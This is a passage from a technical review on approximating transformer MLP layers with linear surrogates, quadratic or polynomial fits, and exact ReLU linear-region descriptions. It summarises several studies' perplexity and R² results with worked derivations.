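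Balogh measured perplexity instead of R², in six models from two families. For each layer, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and chose W and b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

with λ = 0.01. The second term discourages large weights on input directions that hardly vary. Balogh then replaced that one MLP with Wx + b at every position and left the rest of the model alone.

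| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
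| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

The range for GPT-2 Medium leaves out layer 0, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. The damage figures for Pythia-2.8B may be somewhat too high, because each output coordinate has 2,560 weights to estimate from only 10,000 tokens, which raises the risk of overfitting.

*No Free Swap* (2026) reports that deleting a whole layer of GPT-2 Medium, attention included, raises perplexity by 5.1% for layer 5, 5.4% for layer 15 and 6.5% for layer 13. Replacing an MLP in that part of the network with a linear surrogate raises it by about 1.6% to 2.5%. The surrogate probably helps, but deleting the entire layer also raises perplexity only modestly, so we can't attribute the small rise after linearising entirely to the linear part of the MLP.

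### Sending only some tokens through the matrix

Balogh next trained a gate to choose between the surrogate and the full MLP at each position. To make the training labels, Balogh computed δ, the loss with the surrogate minus the loss with the full MLP, and labeled positions with δ at or below the median "linear is fine" and the rest "needs the MLP". The simplest gate is a logistic classifier, sigmoid(w · x + b), with one weight per input coordinate and a constant b. It sends a position to the surrogate if the result exceeds 0.5. Larger gates did no better overall.

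In the GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25% to 56% of positions through the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But they were poor at identifying which positions needed the MLP, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random position where the matrix is good enough above a random position that needs the MLP, so guessing gives 0.5.

The distribution of δ explains this. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45. The worst 5% of positions therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average loss, which is about the total increase in loss from replacing a middle layer. Across the other 95%, gains and losses roughly cancel. A gate can misclassify most of those positions with little effect on the average loss, as long as it correctly classifies some of the positions with large δ. The labels also lower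 the AUC, because positions just above and just below the median get different labels even though their δ values barely differ.

The same arithmetic makes the "less than 1%" figure less impressive. If replacing a layer at every position raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should raise it by roughly 0.8%. The evidence that the gate chooses positions well comes mainly from the layers where perplexity fell below the original, which were 4 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and 1 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B. Those gains were at most 0.25%. For GPT-2 Medium, Balogh kept the best of four gate designs per layer, and the evaluation text had only 12,000 tokens, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

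Balogh also asked whether certain words always need the full MLP. Thirteen token features, including frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in δ, although the gate had at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh then listed 221 tokens whose average δ in layer 12 exceeded 0.05. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 stayed above that threshold, and 40 had a negative average. The tokens' original averages had a correlation of 0.041 with their averages in those articles and −0.062 with their averages on LAMBADA, a benchmark of passages from fiction.

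A fixed list of words is clearly useless for routing, but that doesn't prove that the word itself is irrelevant. Some averages rested on as few as ten observations of a very skewed quantity, and the highest averages were selected, so they were almost certain to fall on new text. Balogh concludes that context determines the routing, because in the last layer a gate given only the contextual part of the input scored 0.605, against 0.567 for one given only the token's embedding. In layer 12, however, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.575 and 0.568, and neither gate predicted δ well in either layer.

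### Were some of the nonlinear layers harmful?

Balogh's boldest claim is that the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". The evidence comes from replacing all four with fixed matrices and training the rest of the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. Balogh then froze everything except 262,000 gate parameters, which mix the linear and nonlinear paths, and trained those for 3,000 more steps.

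| Version | Change in Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four layers linearised, no training | +17.9% |
| Four layers linearised, 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four layers linearised, continued training | −13.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all MLPs kept | −14.8% |
| Linear and nonlinear paths mixed by gates | −17.3% |

GPT-2's original training data didn't include Wikipedia, so almost any training on Wikipedia improves its score there. The linearised model should therefore be compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which Balogh describes as having the same compute budget. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better (14.8% against 13.5%). If the four MLPs had been harmful, the model without them should have done better instead.

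The gated model's perplexity was about 3% lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but it still had nonlinear paths at those layers, along with four extra matrices and the gates. The result supports adding a linear path beside the MLP and learning how to mix the two, at least for Wikipedia text.

The gains did not carry over to fiction. On LAMBADA, perplexity was 38.6% above the original after the 2,000 steps. Balogh attributes this increase to specialisation on Wikipedia text rather than to linearisation, but perplexity was already 36.7% above the original before any fine-tuning. Balogh had fitted the matrices on Wikipedia, and they seem to be a worse substitute for the MLPs on other text.

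Whipp ran a similar control on single layers of GPT-2 Small. Training only the linear replacement for layer 1's MLP for 200 steps brought perplexity 6.9 points below the original model's, but giving the original MLP the same training lowered it by 20.7 points. In layer 10, the trained linear replacement was still 2.0 points worse than the original model, while the trained MLP was 20.4 points better.

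### Why a cheap replacement may not be a linear layer

The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past a changed MLP, and later layers respond to the altered stream. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which one attention layer compensates when another is disabled, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. A small rise in perplexity may therefore mean that the layer is nearly linear, that its output matters little, or that other layers compensate for the error.

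Whipp's measurements separate fit from cost. In llama-160m, a matrix explains 96% of the variance in layer 0's output, yet using it raises perplexity by 76 points from a baseline of about 41. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix for layer 0 explains only 79% and costs 2.6 points from a baseline of about 64. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, is a more extreme case. Linear maps for two of its layers explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, but swapping in the fitted replacements cost 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8. (The true linear share is probably higher than 7%. The median output coordinate had a negative R² on held-out tokens, a typical sign of overfitting.)

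Compensation should become harder as more layers change at once. In GPT-2 Medium, linearising any one of layers 4 to 15 alone raises perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If those increases compounded, replacing all twelve layers would raise perplexity by at most 34%. Balogh measured an increase of 246% before fine-tuning. Each surrogate was fitted to the original model's activations, and it receives different inputs once the earlier layers change.

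### Why GPT-2 and Pythia differ

The penalty for linearising a single layer is at most 3.7% in GPT-2 Large, but it reaches 513% at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. Model size doesn't explain the gap. As Pythia models grow, the median penalty falls, but the penalty at layer 0 jumps from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 513% at 2.8 billion.

Balogh suspects that the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia comes from their layout. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has updated it, whereas in Pythia the two work in parallel on the same input, so the MLP may have to do more by itself. The models also encode token positions differently. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests two other reasons why GPT-2 tolerates deleted layers better. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy, and it has fewer parameters per layer, so each deletion removes less.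 If so, GPT-2 could also tolerate linear replacements better because the rest of the network compensates for them, rather than because its MLPs are more linear.

Whipp's fits support this second view. In layers 5 to 9, GPT-2 Small's MLPs are much less linear than Pythia-160m's, with R² values of 0.22 to 0.40 compared with 0.71 to 0.84. The sequential layout doesn't guarantee linear MLPs, since llama-160m also uses it and its R² values are only 0.37 to 0.56 in layers 4 to 10.

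Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". His comparison of two models shows that width, depth and the choice of GELU are not sufficient explanations. It can't rule out architecture altogether, because the models differ in layout and position encoding as well as in training. Razzhigaev and colleagues provide better evidence for learning. They fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, and what the layers added became more linear in all 28 cases, although the architecture stayed the same.

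### Larger models and harder tests

Tests on larger models mostly replace many layers at once. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced a run of consecutive transformer layers, making up a quarter of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with one fitted matrix. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice and similar benchmarks fell from 70% to 63%, but perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to between 15.9 and 20.2. A competing method that deleted layers without replacing them kept 58% accuracy while its perplexity reached 2,217, so benchmark accuracy alone can hide severe damage. The experiment replaced attention layers too, so it doesn't isolate the MLP.

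In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced only the activation function, GELU, with a straight line in every MLP layer of Falcon-7B. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to 0. This is a harsher test than Balogh's because it affects every layer and fits the line to the activation function rather than to the layer's output.

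They had more success with a partly linear version. In Falcon-7B, about 65% of a neuron's pre-activations fall within a fifth of its total range, so Hu and colleagues fitted a line aᵢz + cᵢ to each neuron's most common range. If every neuron stays in its range, the whole layer reduces to one matrix and a constant, Cx + B. When a predictor flags neurons outside their ranges, the system corrects their contributions:

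MLP(x) ≈ Cx + B + Σ over flagged i of [σ(zᵢ) − (aᵢzᵢ + cᵢ)] wᵢ

This removed up to 80% of the MLP parameters, and a practical version ran 1.6 times as fast with a 10.9% loss of accuracy. Like Balogh's gate, the method saves computation by treating common cases linearly and keeping the nonlinear function for exceptions, but here the exceptions are individual neurons instead of whole token positions.

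Depth also matters in larger models. *Olica* (2025) prunes the MLP layers of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B and fits a linear map to the lost output. The map recovered this output well mainly in the shallower layers.

Perplexity on ordinary text may also understate how much the nonlinearity matters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a model trained on ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles, solved 53.75% on the first attempt with SwiGLU and 29.75% with plain SiLU. Replacing SwiGLU with plain SiLU in Shazeer's text model raised the loss by only about 3%. This suggests that puzzle-solving depends more on the multiplication between gate and up readings than Wikipedia-style evaluations would reveal, though it doesn't test a linear MLP, because plain SiLU is still nonlinear.

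## Can a polynomial stand in for the layer?

A matrix adds up the effects of separate input coordinates, but it can't make the effect of one coordinate depend on another. Language requires such dependence, for example when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The simplest function that provides it is a product. Suppose s is positive for favourable words and negative for unfavourable ones, and n is 1 after a negation and 0 otherwise. Then s − 2ns equals s without a negation and −s with one. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products like ns. Its degree is the largest number of factors in any of these products, so a quadratic has degree 2 and a cubic has degree 3.

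Quadratics appeal to interpretability researchers because their coefficients form matrices. For a single output, a quadratic has the form

xᵀQx + w · x + c

where Q is a symmetric matrix holding the weights on all the products of two coordinates. Every symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors v_k, perpendicular directions of length 1, each with an eigenvalue λ_k, and

xᵀQx = Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)²

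Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. The terms do not interact, so if only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions summarise the matrix. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². For inputs of 0 or 1, this pair of terms works as an AND gate, because the terms cancel when only one input is 1, and when both are 1 the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

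### Layers that are exactly quadratic

A bilinear layer, which is a gated MLP without the activation function, needs no approximation. Neuron i multiplies its gate reading g_i · x by its up reading u_i · x, and the layer adds the product times the write vector w_i. Along any output direction n, the layer's output is therefore

n · MLP(x) = Σ_i (n · w_i)(g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀQx

with Q = ½ Σ_i (n · w_i)(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ). Anyone with the weights can compute Q for a chosen n and find its eigenvectors without running the model on any text.

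Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this first for networks that classify MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each network had a single bilinear layer, and each digit supplied one output direction. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. Drawn as images, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke of a 5 in slightly different places, and the next two responded to its lower part. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

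The pictures were this clear only because Pearce and colleagues added noise to the training images. Without noise, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edges. This was a flaw in the network, not the method, and the researchers used it to build masks that made the network misclassify images when applied to their borders.

They also tested the decomposition on a task where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained a bilinear network to answer "true" when an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A single squared term can do this, because (v · x)² is large whether x matches v or its opposite. The decomposition returned one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture.

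Language models are harder because the useful output directions are not known in advance. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they examined an output feature that makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions were between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words. Neither kind had much effect without the other. The feature's interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), the same pattern as the product x₁x₂. Values computed from these two eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and at 0.76 for large activations.

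The researchers chose that example by hand, but they also measured many features in models of 162 million and 335 million parameters. The correlation with a feature's activation averaged about 0.65 using a single eigenvector, and exceeded 0.75 for most features using two. These figures cover only tokens on which the feature was active, and a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to 56% of the variance. They also depend heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model was the same, so the simplicity of these matrices depends partly on which directions the autoencoder learns.

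Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, even though a network can use directions that aren't. If an output depends on many overlapping directions, the eigenvectors will mix them, so an eigenvector may not represent a single property.

### What a quadratic layer costs

If bilinear layers are easier to analyse, one could build models with them. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer had a lower loss than ReLU and a slightly higher one than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap on children's stories, where the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. But bilinear layers ran faster, and with equal training time the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

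The gap also seems small in larger models. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters to a fixed loss and found the two kinds of MLP layer "basically the same". Smaller models in the same set-up did much worse with polynomial components. Riggs suspects this is because other researchers had tuned the set-up for a standard transformer of that size.

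On images the difference can be larger. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, report 84.6% accuracy on pictures of clothing with a bilinear layer and 86.8% with SwiGLU. A layer with their proposed gate function, which is close to quadratic for moderate inputs but grows more slowly for large ones, reached 86.2%. The layer's leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities above 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. However, the layer is not exactly quadratic, so its eigenvectors don't account for its entire output.

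An exact polynomial is also hard to use across several layers. Feeding one quadratic into another gives degree 4, and twelve stacked bilinear layers give a degree of up to 4,096. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that writing out all the coefficients of a deep network can be impractical, but that the coefficients factor into separate pieces, one for each layer.

### Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary layer

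No quadratic matches a GELU or SwiGLU layer exactly. Belrose and Rigg wanted an approximation that depended on the layer's weights rather than on a particular dataset, so they did not run text through the layer and fit a polynomial by regression. They instead assumed that the input x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and covariance, so it adds the least further structure. They could then calculate the best coefficients from the weights.

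For a linear fit Wx + b, least squares gives

W = Cov(f, x) Σ⁻¹ and b = E[f] − Wμ

where f is the layer's output. The difficult part is Cov(f, x), since f contains the activation function. But each pre-activation y_i = r_i · x + b_i is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and is therefore Gaussian too. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, then states that

Cov(σ(y_i), x_j) = E[σ′(y_i)] Cov(y_i, x_j)

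In other words, the activation function changes the covariance only by a factor equal to its average slope. If D̄ is the diagonal matrix of these average slopes, then Cov(f, x) = W_out D̄ W_in Σ. The two factors of Σ cancel, which leaves

W = W_out D̄ W_in

This formula is the layer's Jacobian with each neuron's slope replaced by its average. So the best linear surrogate for Gaussian inputs is the average of the layer's local linearisations. For a ReLU neuron, the average slope is the probability that the neuron is on.

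In the three-neuron layer from the first section, with independent standard normal inputs, neuron 1 is on 24% of the time and neurons 2 and 3 are each on half the time. The best matrix has rows (−0.26, 0.74) and (0.5, −0.5).

For a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg use a change of variables. They treat every product x_j x_k as an additional input and fit a linear function of the longer list. This requires averages such as E[σ(y) x_j x_k], which involve three related variables. They split each input into a part that y predicts and an independent remainder, x_j = α_j + β_j y + ε_j, and multiply out:

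E[σ(y) x_j x_k] = β_jβ_k E[σ(y)y²] + (α_jβ_k + α_kβ_j) E[σ(y)y] + (α_jα_k + Cov(ε_j, ε_k)) E[σ(y)]

Every average on the right involves only y, so it is a one-dimensional integral. The same method works for gated neurons, which multiply σ(y) by a second linear function of x.

For a single Gaussian, the result is again simple. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for standard normal inputs, in which the coefficients at each degree are averages of the function's derivatives. For a plain MLP, the quadratic part along an output direction n therefore has the matrix

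Q = ½ Σ_i (n · w_i) E[σ″(y_i)] r_i r_iᵀ

which multiplies deviations from the mean input. Each neuron contributes the square of its own reading. For ReLU, E[σ″(y_i)] is the probability density of y_i at zero, so a neuron contributes more to the quadratic if its pre-activation is often close to the point where it switches on or off.

The calculation takes much more computation when the inputs follow a mixture of several Gaussians. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of two pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg could not solve a system with a matrix that large, so they started from the solution for standard normal inputs and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for this method, because the number of coefficients grows by a factor of the input dimension with each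 additional degree.

### A quadratic fit to a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. At the end of training, the quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's output on synthetic images. These images came from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real classes. People have trouble distinguishing samples from such a mixture from real MNIST digits, so it is reasonable to use them in place of real images here, but few other datasets are so close to Gaussian.

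Belrose and Rigg also fitted polynomials at many points during training. The linear fit worsened sharply from somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000 until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit stayed nearly constant. They conclude that the network first learns mostly linear features and then moves to features that depend on pairs of pixels. This agrees with earlier evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones.

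Belrose and Rigg then tested whether the linear fit had found the directions the network relies on. The fit maps 784 pixels to ten digit scores, so it depends on at most ten directions in the space of images. They ranked these directions by importance and removed them from every test image. Removing the top four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%. With all ten removed, the network did no better than chance, although people could still read the digits. The polynomials' accuracy fell along with the network's.

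This is good evidence that the linear fit found directions that matter to the network. It is weaker evidence about the quadratic terms, because the directions came from the linear fit alone.

### One neuron by hand

A single ReLU neuron illustrates when a polynomial will fit well. Suppose its pre-activation z is Gaussian. The Hermite expansion writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under the Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that cutting off this sum at any degree gives the best fit of that degree. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) gives an identity that splits the variance of the neuron's output by degree. The term of degree k contributes c_k²/k!, where c_k is its coefficient.

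For ReLU, c₁ is the probability that the neuron is on, and c₂ is the height of the standard normal density at the switching point, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

- The variance of the output is ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341.
- The linear term contributes 0.5² = 0.25, or 73% of the variance, as in the first section.
- The squared term contributes 0.399²/2 = 0.080, which brings the total to 97%.

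The best quadratic is 0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z². It is a little too high near zero, but it follows the bend in ReLU quite well over the range where z usually falls.

Now suppose z has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, so the neuron is on only 2.3% of the time:

- The variance of the output is 0.00570.
- The linear term contributes 0.0228² = 0.00052, or 9%.
- The squared term contributes 0.0540²/2 = 0.00146, for a total of 35%.

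The best quadratic is now 0.135 + 0.131z + 0.027z². When z is 1, the neuron outputs 1 but the quadratic gives 0.29. When z is −5, the neuron outputs 0 but the quadratic gives 0.16. A parabola that rises on the right must also rise on the left, so it can't stay flat over most of the range and then rise.

The same calculation for other means and degrees gives these shares of variance explained:

| Mean of z | Time on | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
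|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 35% | 69% | 88% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 1% | 6% | 20% | 46% |

The less often a neuron fires, the higher the degree a polynomial needs to approximate it. Quadratics are therefore less suited to describing sparse layers, such as those of the T5 model in which an average of 2.7% of neurons were active.

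A layer's R² also depends on how much variance each neuron contributes. If all write vectors have the same length, a neuron that is on half the time contributes about 60 times as much variance as one with a mean pre-activation of −2. A few neurons that are often on can therefore give a layer a high R² even if a quadratic misrepresents most of its neurons. Real pre-activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so the table is a guide to the trend, and the percentages will differ in a real model.

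### Polynomials in GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh looked for polynomial structure in GPT-2 Small and found almost none. The test had several steps:

1. Run 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and record each MLP layer's inputs and outputs.
2. Fit the best linear map and subtract its prediction from the output, which leaves the nonlinear residual.
3. Keep the 10% of tokens with the largest residual.
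4. Reduce the input to its 50 principal components, the directions in which it varies most.
5. Fit polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residual on 70% of these tokens, and score them on the remaining 30%.

In layer 9, no degree of polynomial explained more than 6% of the variance, and higher degrees did worse. In layer 11, the last layer, the best polynomial explained 26%. Adding information about the three tokens on either side did not improve the fit.

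A single polynomial might fail because different kinds of token need different polynomials. Balogh therefore sorted the layer-9 tokens into groups by five methods, using the inputs, the directions of the residuals, or both, and fitted a polynomial to each group. The best group reached an R² of 0.021. The average R² over groups was negative for every method, so on average the polynomials did worse on new tokens than a constant would have. Splitting function words into as many as 16 groups improved the fit on the training tokens but not on new ones.

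Paragraph breaks were the one exception. For these tokens, a cubic explained 45% of the residual in layer 11, and using it in place of the MLP's output changed perplexity by only 0.1%. Balogh thinks that a paragraph break activates one consistent pattern of neurons, and that polynomials fit other tokens poorly because the layer works as a set of switches.

### Was the test fair to polynomials?

A cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms if it includes every product, and a degree-7 polynomial has 264 million. The training set had about 7,000 tokens (70% of a tenth of 100,000), so even the cubic has more than three unknown coefficients per token. A regression with that many coefficients can match the training tokens closely and still predict badly on new ones, even if the true function is a cubic. Balogh used ridge regression, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

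That regression seems impractical to run in the ordinary way, and the paper does not specify which products it included. The fit may have used only powers of single coordinates, such as x₁² and x₁³, and no mixed products, such as x₁x₂. It would then have only 350 terms at degree 7, but it couldn't represent an interaction between coordinates. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, powers of each explain none of the variance in x₁x₂, so even a bilinear layer could fail the test.

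A further check in Balogh's paper bears on both worries. For cubics in layer 9, Balogh varied the number of principal components:

| Components | Terms with all products | Terms with single powers only | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 30 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 60 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 23,426 | 150 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 176,851 | 300 | 0.038 |

With ten components, even a full cubic has only 286 terms, and 7,000 tokens are easily enough to fit them. The fit explained only 4%, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. But the score hardly changes as the number of possible terms rises from 286 to 176,851. That would be surprising if the regression included all products of components, and is easier to understand if it used only powers of single components.

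The ten-component test also has a weakness, because it discards 758 of the 768 input dimensions. Balogh reports that 50 components keep more than 95% of the input's variance, but a neuron can depend on a direction in which the input varies very little. Whipp's experiments with gradient descent showed that a few directions in GPT-2's MLP inputs vary far more than the rest, so the largest components may carry little of what the layer responds to.

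A fairer test would keep all 768 dimensions. Fitting a full quadratic by regression would then take far more than 7,000 tokens, because it has about 296,000 terms. A small bilinear layer trained to copy the residual would be easier to fit, since its number of neurons limits the number of coefficients. Until someone runs such a test, Balogh's result is solid evidence against a simple polynomial in the main input directions, but weak evidence against a quadratic in all of them.

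### Why the two results are compatible

An R² above 0.95 on MNIST and one below 0.06 in GPT-2 look contradictory, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Belrose and Rigg | Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Digit classifier with one hidden layer | Layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2 Small |
| Inputs | Synthetic images from a Gaussian mixture | Wikipedia text |
| Quantity fitted | The whole output | What the best linear fit leaves over |
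| Cases scored | All | The 10% with the largest residual |
| Input dimensions | All 784 | Mostly 50 of 768 |
| Best R² | Above 0.95 | 0.06 and 0.26 |

A quadratic can score well on a layer's whole output while explaining little of the residual, the part that a linear map misses. If a linear map explains 94% of the output and a quadratic explains 95.5%, the quadratic accounts for only a quarter of the residual, which is about Balogh's figure for layer 11. In the worked example, the quadratic explains 88% of the residual for the neuron that is on half the time, and 28% for the one that is on 2.3% of the time.

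Selecting the hardest tenth of the tokens is another reason to expect a weaker fit. The layer departs most from a linear map on these tokens, and a polynomial that works on ordinary tokens can fail on them. The selection suits Balogh's question of whether the strongly nonlinear cases have a smooth structure, but it doesn't show what share of the layer's total output a quadratic could explain.

A Gaussian mixture imitates MNIST closely, but there is also reason to doubt that a Gaussian would imitate the inputs to a language model's MLP. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, trained small "student" networks to copy the middle MLP layers of three language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. On activations from real text, students that chose a few neurons from a large pool for each token beat ordinary students with the same number of active neurons,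 and in some cases matched them with an eighth as many. When Boix-Adsera replaced the activations with Gaussian samples of the same mean and covariance, the advantage nearly disappeared. Structure in real inputs beyond their mean and covariance therefore affects which surrogates work. A polynomial that is optimal for Gaussian inputs need not be close to optimal for text, although Boix-Adsera did not fit any polynomials.

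Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption may be too restrictive. They recommend using their formula as a starting point and then training the polynomial on samples of the real inputs. They suggest transformers as a future application but tested none.

### Polynomials in larger language models

Engineers already use polynomials in larger models, but for a different purpose. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read, but it directly supports only additions and multiplications, so GELU and SiLU need substitutes. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) lists 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 as one replacement for GELU. This replacement is crude because it never falls below 0.375. More careful methods use a polynomial of degree 4 or less in a short interval around zero, where GELU bends, and straight lines outside it.

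*SPA* (2026) uses an identity to simplify the approximation. GELU, SiLU and ReLU all satisfy A(x) − A(−x) = x, so each is x/2 plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. Only that function needs approximating. The identity also explains why the cubic term added nothing for the worked neuron with mean zero.

*NanoZK* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly, gives degree-7 polynomials that approximate GELU and SiLU between −6 and 6. GPT-2's values almost always fall inside that range. If every neuron uses such a polynomial, the whole layer becomes a polynomial of degree 7 in its inputs. Polynomials of sufficiently high degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. A good polynomial therefore exists even though Balogh failed to find one, and the practical question is how many terms it needs.

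Multiplied out, a general polynomial of degree 7 in the 768 input variables of a GPT-2 Small layer has about 3 × 10¹⁶ coefficients for each output. A polynomial replacement for the layer is compact only if we leave it as 3,072 separate neurons, each with its own read vector and write vector. This form helps with encryption, but it is no simpler to understand than the original layer.

The largest model that Pearce and colleagues made quadratic was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers. SwiGLU's activation function is x · sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues trained the model further, gradually lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and then continuing for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with β kept at 1, which makes perplexity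 about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and they had tried only one schedule.

So a language model of that size can do nearly as well with purely quadratic MLP layers. But all of its weights could change during the 400 million tokens of training, and the experiment did not measure how close the original layers were to quadratic. The converted model's eigenvectors may therefore differ from anything the original TinyLlama computed.

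## Is there an exact description of the layer, and how long is it?

Linear maps and polynomials only approximate an MLP layer, but a ReLU layer also has an exact description made of ordinary matrices. ReLU in effect multiplies each pre-activation by 1 or 0. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on at input x and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then

MLP(x) = W_out D(x) (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

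As long as x changes without switching any neuron on or off, D(x) stays the same and the layer is a single affine map with the matrix W_out D(x) W_in, which is also the layer's Jacobian. Researchers call the set of inputs with the same on/off pattern a linear region.

### Regions in the plane

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, neuron 1 switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Neurons 2 and 3 both switch along the line x₁ = x₂, in opposite directions. The two lines cut the plane into four regions:

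| Region | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | 1 and 2 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 2x₁ − 2x₂) |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ < x₂ | 1 and 3 | (2x₂ − 1, x₂ − x₁) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ > x₂ | 2 | (0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ < x₂ | 3 | (x₂ − x₁, x₂ − x₁) |

When an input crosses the boundary of neuron i, the region's matrix gains or loses the term w_i r_iᵀ, the product of that neuron's write and read vectors. The output doesn't jump, because the neuron's activation is zero at the boundary.

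Three neurons could in principle have 2³ = 8 on/off patterns. Changing neuron 3's read vector from (−1, 1) to (−1, 2) gives three lines that cross at three different points, which raises the number of regions from four to seven. The eighth pattern, with only neuron 1 on, would require x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 2x₂. Then neither coordinate could be positive, so their sum could not exceed 1 and neuron 1 would be off.

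With more than two inputs, the boundaries are hyperplanes, flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum number of regions for n neurons and d inputs as

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

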